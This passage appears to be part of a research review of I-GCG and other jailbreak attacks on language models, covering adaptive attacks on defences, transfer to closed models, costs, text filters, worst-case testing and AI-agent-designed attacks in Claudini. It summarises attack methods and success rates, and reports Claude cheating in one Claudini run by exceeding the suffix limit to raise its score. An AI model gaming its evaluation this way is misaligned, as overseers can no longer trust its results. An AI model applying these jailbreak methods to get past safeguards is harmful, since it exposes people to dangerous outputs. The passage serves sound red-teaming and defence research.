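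Preference training may not be the cause of Llama-2's resistance. Meade and colleagues also trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by imitation and one on preferences, and GCG broke both equally easily. They suggest that preference training may have failed to help because the model was small or the data limited. Still, this is their only comparison in which the training method was the main difference. Meta's data, or its rounds of training on handwritten attacks, could explain Llama-2's resistance just as well.

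### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Low success rates for GCG or I-GCG are weak evidence that a defence works, because neither attack takes the defence into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The defences included added prompts, training on known attacks, and input or output filters. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

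Only two of the 12 defences were mainly for jailbreaks. Most of the others address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest. A learning-based attack succeeded on 98% of requests with RPO, the defensive prompt against which I-GCG had an 86% success rate, and on 100% with Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against jailbreaks.

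Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with readable text, such as a language model that proposes prompts and learns from the results. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a public competition, taken together, succeeded every time. Yet the gradient-based attack that Nasr and colleagues ran against RPO succeeded on 96% of requests. Gradient-based attacks can therefore work well when somebody adapts them, but a failed one is little evidence that a defence is robust.

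That affects how to read the 12% for Zephyr-R2D2. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise. Drawing on earlier work with image models, they say that only training that generates new attacks as it goes has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it generates. R2D2, which wasn't among the 12 defences, trains this way. Its resistance to GCG and I-GCG and its weaker protection against PAIR and TAP are what we would expect from their argument.

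More recent defences face the same difficulty. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows that a version of GCG adapted to it gets past both its detector and its countermeasures. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) try to make the defence adapt too. A small model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model, and keeps learning from the prompts that the main model refuses. They report better protection than five earlier defences against five attacks, including I-GCG, but those attacks already existed and were not designed with this defence in mind.

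Jia's defensive work on language models has also focused on protection outside the model. Jia coauthored a 2023 method for detecting jailbreaks in multimodal systems and a 2025 paper on jailbreak detection at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. A talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia the same year was about firewalls for language models. Nasr and colleagues tested four other detectors, all meant to catch prompt injection. Their automated attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

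## Are these attacks a practical threat or a worst-case test?

I-GCG would be a practical threat if people who want harmful answers had good reason to use it. That depends on how much compute the attack takes, who can run it and what else an attacker could do. Its value as a worst-case test depends on how thoroughly it searches for jailbreaks.

### The cost of a jailbreak

Anyone can download the models in the I-GCG experiments. The searches ran on an A100, a data-centre processor that cloud companies rent out by the hour. Jia and colleagues report each attack's total running time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dividing that time by the number of successes gives the average time per jailbreak.

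| Attack | Time for 50 requests | Successes | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 38.3 hours | 27 | 85 minutes |
| AutoDAN | 5.7 hours | 13 | 26 minutes |
| PAIR | 2.3 hours | 5 | 28 minutes |
| TAP | 2.2 hours | 2 | 66 minutes |
| I-GCG | 4.2 hours | 50 | 5 minutes |

PAIR and TAP got through the 50 requests faster than I-GCG, but they succeeded so rarely that each success took longer.

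Most of I-GCG's speed comes from its starting suffix. Adding only that suffix to GCG cut the total to 13.5 hours, while adding only the new opening raised it to 71.6 hours, because that opening is a harder target. I-GCG's 4.2-hour total matches 50 searches of 55 steps at about 5.5 seconds a step, so it seems to leave out the earlier search that produced the starting suffix. That search could have taken up to an hour and a half, but an attacker has to run it only once. Computing time is not much of an obstacle for anyone who has the weights.

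### Do the suffixes work on closed models?

The threat would be much broader if suffixes found on small open models also worked on closed ones. Jia and colleagues tested this twice, searching for suffixes on Vicuna-7B alone for the 2024 preprint and on both Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B for the ICLR version. They tried the suffixes on two other open models and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were OpenAI's main models in 2023.

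| Source models | Attack | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Starling-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Vicuna | I-GCG | 26% | 20% | 22% | 4% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco | GCG | 52% | 54% | 86% | 20% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco | I-GCG | 62% | 62% | 90% | 24% |

I-GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 22% to 90% between the two versions, but ordinary GCG's rose from 10% to 86%, so the change in set-up explains most of the increase. The second source model probably helped, since a suffix that works on two models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Jia and colleagues say the later experiment follows the settings of the original GCG work, so other conditions may have changed too. If they used their usual 50 requests, I-GCG beat GCG by only two requests on each closed model in the later experiment, which could easily be chance. In the preprint, they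 listed transfer as still needing improvement.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, offer an explanation for why transfer is so unreliable. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the sets of inputs that jailbreak models A and B, and let $S_A$ be the part of $F_A$ that a search on model A can find. Transfer from A to B is reliable when the share

$$\frac{|S_A \cap F_B|}{|S_A|}$$

is close to one. Yang and colleagues argue that GCG's objective restricts $S_A$ to inputs peculiar to model A. It demands an opening that the model might not naturally use even when it complies, and it penalises harmless differences in wording or formatting towards the end of that opening.

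They relaxed both requirements and searched on Llama-3-8B for a single text that would work on 20 requests. They then tested it on 200 requests to seven other models. The average success rate was 50.3%, compared with 18.4% for a lightly adapted GCG. Dropping the first requirement alone raised the average to 44.8%, which was most of the improvement.

Success rates varied widely around this average. The new attack succeeded on about 88% of requests to Vicuna and Qwen2 and 72% to GPT-3.5, but only 21% to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.5% to GPT-4. When the search ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat instead, the rate was 16.7% on GPT-4 and 5.2% on Llama-3-8B. Better objectives improved transfer a lot against models that were already easy to attack, but much less against the others. In one example, GPT-4 replied to a GCG prompt by pointing out that the text was jumbled and the request unclear.

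This explanation doesn't fully fit I-GCG's results. Its opening is longer and less natural than GCG's, which should make transfer worse, yet I-GCG did slightly better than GCG in both of Jia and colleagues' experiments. The other two changes may have offset this, but neither experiment tested those changes separately.

Transfer rates for closed models also go out of date. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some closed models began to resist Zou and colleagues' suffixes soon after publication. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies improved the models or put filters in front of them.

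### Easier ways to get the same answers

The 90% success rate for GPT-3.5 looks less impressive beside the results in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025). A single handwritten prompt template, with no suffix, succeeded on all 50 of the paper's AdvBench requests to a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5. An attacker did not need to rent a processor and search for suffixes on Vicuna.

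The same template worked on only 28% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and none to GPT-4o or the Llama-2 chat models. For these models, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a suffix and improved it by random search, which makes random changes and keeps those that make a compliant first word more likely. This needs no gradients, only the model's probabilities for its first word, which OpenAI's interface had supplied since December 2023. The success rate rose to 96% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on Llama-2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also reached 100% on GPT-4o after they revised the template.

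So an attacker could run random search directly on a closed model, whereas I-GCG would have to rely on transfer. Gradients do make the search stronger, though. In Jia and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, both methods reached 100% when they started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, but without that head start, I-GCG succeeded on 82% of requests and random search on 50%.

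Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked Zephyr-R2D2, which was trained against GCG. Their usual template with random search succeeded on 12% of requests, the same rate as I-GCG. A prompt with a different structure succeeded on 90% without random search and 100% with it. The model had learned to resist a request followed by a suffix, but much of that resistance disappeared when the prompt took another form.

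Companies can make direct search harder. Anthropic did not expose output probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tried suffixes they had found on GPT-4. These succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus. Two earlier search attacks stopped working after OpenAI changed an interface feature they relied on. But Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of Claude's answer. Using that feature and the template, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on all the Claude models they tried, without a search.

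Anyone with a model's weights can do the same thing on their own computer. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes. A person who wants harmful answers from a downloaded model therefore has little reason to run I-GCG on it.

White-box suffix attacks make more practical sense when someone other than the attacker runs the model. Suppose a company builds a customer-service chatbot on an open model. An outsider can't retrain the company's copy or write the start of its answers, but they can download the same weights, search for a suffix on their own computer and paste it into the chat. Boreiko and colleagues assume nearly the same situation, in which the attacker can use the weights to prepare a message but can't change the chatbot's instructions or begin its reply.

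All these results come from laboratory experiments, which measure what an attacker could do and not how often attackers do it.

### Does it matter that the text looks unnatural?

Boreiko and colleagues built a filter for unnatural text by counting how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. They set it to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. It stopped nearly all the attacks by GCG and by Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search when those attacks were not adapted to evade it.

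The filter was much less effective against attacks adapted to pass it, both on Llama-2-7B and on other models. Across ten models, it reduced the average success rate of random search from 89% to 82% and that of GCG from 28% to 24%. Attacks designed to produce readable text succeeded less often, with AutoDAN averaging 19% and PAIR 13%.

A stricter filter stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages. When Boreiko and colleagues used a filter that rejected 5% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the lenient filter worked badly in some languages. It rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones.

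Boreiko and colleagues also measured each attack's computation in arithmetic operations, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the hardware. In a test on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the median random search took about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations without a filter and $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ with their filter. An A100 can in theory do $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations in under three minutes, although real programs run well below that speed. The older kind of filter, which uses the language model's own perplexity, raised the number of operations to $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ but left the success rate at 62%.

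Boreiko and colleagues think the extra computation needed for an attack gives a false sense of security, because the jailbreaks still exist and attackers only need more computation to find them. They are right if the aim is to learn whether the model is robust. For a company trying to discourage attackers, making each attack take about four and a half times as much computation does help, but only a little when the attack originally took a few minutes of computing.

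### The case for a worst-case test

Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on adversarial robustness should aim mainly at lasting insight into how to make models robust, and less at protecting today's products. They define the worst case for an input *x* as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{x' \in C(x)} d\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr),$$

where *f* is the model, *C*(*x*) is the set of altered inputs that an attacker may use, and *d* measures how much the output changes. Attacks give only a lower bound on $\delta^*$. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed input can do worse, and the known methods for producing such proofs don't scale to large language models. Researchers therefore have to rely on strong attacks.

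The best argument for giving the attacker the weights is that more information allows a stronger search, and so a tighter bound on the model's robustness, even if real attackers would have less. Schwinn and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that resists attacks only because its weights are secret would fail that standard, and it could lose its protection if the weights leaked.

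Schwinn and colleagues don't think current automated attacks are strong enough to serve as worst-case tests. They point out that skilled people still find jailbreaks that automated searches miss, and that earlier white-box attacks could almost always break undefended image models. I-GCG came much closer to that standard on Llama-2 than GCG had, but its success on a few older models doesn't make it a reliable test for other models.

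They propose simpler tasks for improving the search. One is to make a model use slurs, which a program can detect without judging whether an answer is harmful. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a working input exists, so they could attribute a failed attack to the search, much as Carlini and colleagues could with their test problems on GPT-2.

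The I-GCG study meets some of these standards. Jia and colleagues attacked open models and released their code, so others can repeat the searches. Their judging is harder to repeat because it relied on people and on a closed model that OpenAI could change or withdraw.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests can miss important failures. Real attackers usually face a whole system, with filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of users' behaviour. People also discovered by hand that putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely could jailbreak most of the leading models of the time. A suffix search would never find either trick, because it leaves the request unchanged. I-GCG therefore tests the worst case only over the inputs it can reach, and a model that passed could still fail on a reworded request.

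### Attacks devised by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) extends the search for stronger tests by having AI agents design the attacks. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a method, wrote the code, studied the result and tried again, usually without human help.

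One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that companies can use to filter harmful messages. An attack succeeds if it gets the filter to label a harmful message as safe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published method succeeded 48% of the time and the best agent-designed one 80%. (The tables call that published method "I-GCG", but it is Li and coauthors' method of the same name.)

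The agents also developed attacks by trying to make small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used those attacks for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best attack succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after automated tuning.

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. The 80% attack builds on Jia and colleagues' rule for swapping several tokens in one step, which *Claudini* calls MC-GCG. The agents also sometimes cheated. In one run, after Claude stopped finding legitimate improvements, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for random starting points that happened to score well. This improved its score in development but didn't help on new cases.

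*Claudini* also tests Jia and colleagues' rule by itself on the random-string task, which has no safety content. Across five models, the rule's average loss was 3.88, compared with 4.43 for GCG. After automated tuning of both methods, the averages were 3.20 and 3.26, and GCG had the lower loss on three of the five models. Much of the rule's advantage may have come from GCG's poor default settings. The test leaves out the new opening, which had the largest effect of I-GCG's three changes, so I-GCG as a whole may still outperform a well-tuned GCG. The results are another reason to distrust low success rates from GCG with its default settings.

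*Claudini* argues that anyone proposing a defence should at least have to show that it survives attacks designed by AI agents. The argument is strong because the test is now cheap: the agent subscriptions cost between $20 and $200, and each run used five A100 processors. An agent can also adapt its method to each new defence, which a fixed attack such as I-GCG cannot do.

The same paper argues that the potential for high-risk misuse is limited, because the attacks need the target's weights and are not a dramatic advance on earlier ones. That argument is more convincing for closed models than for open filters. If a company protects a closed model with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, any attacker can download the filter's weights. The attacker would still need the closed model to answer the altered request, and the experiment tested only the filter.
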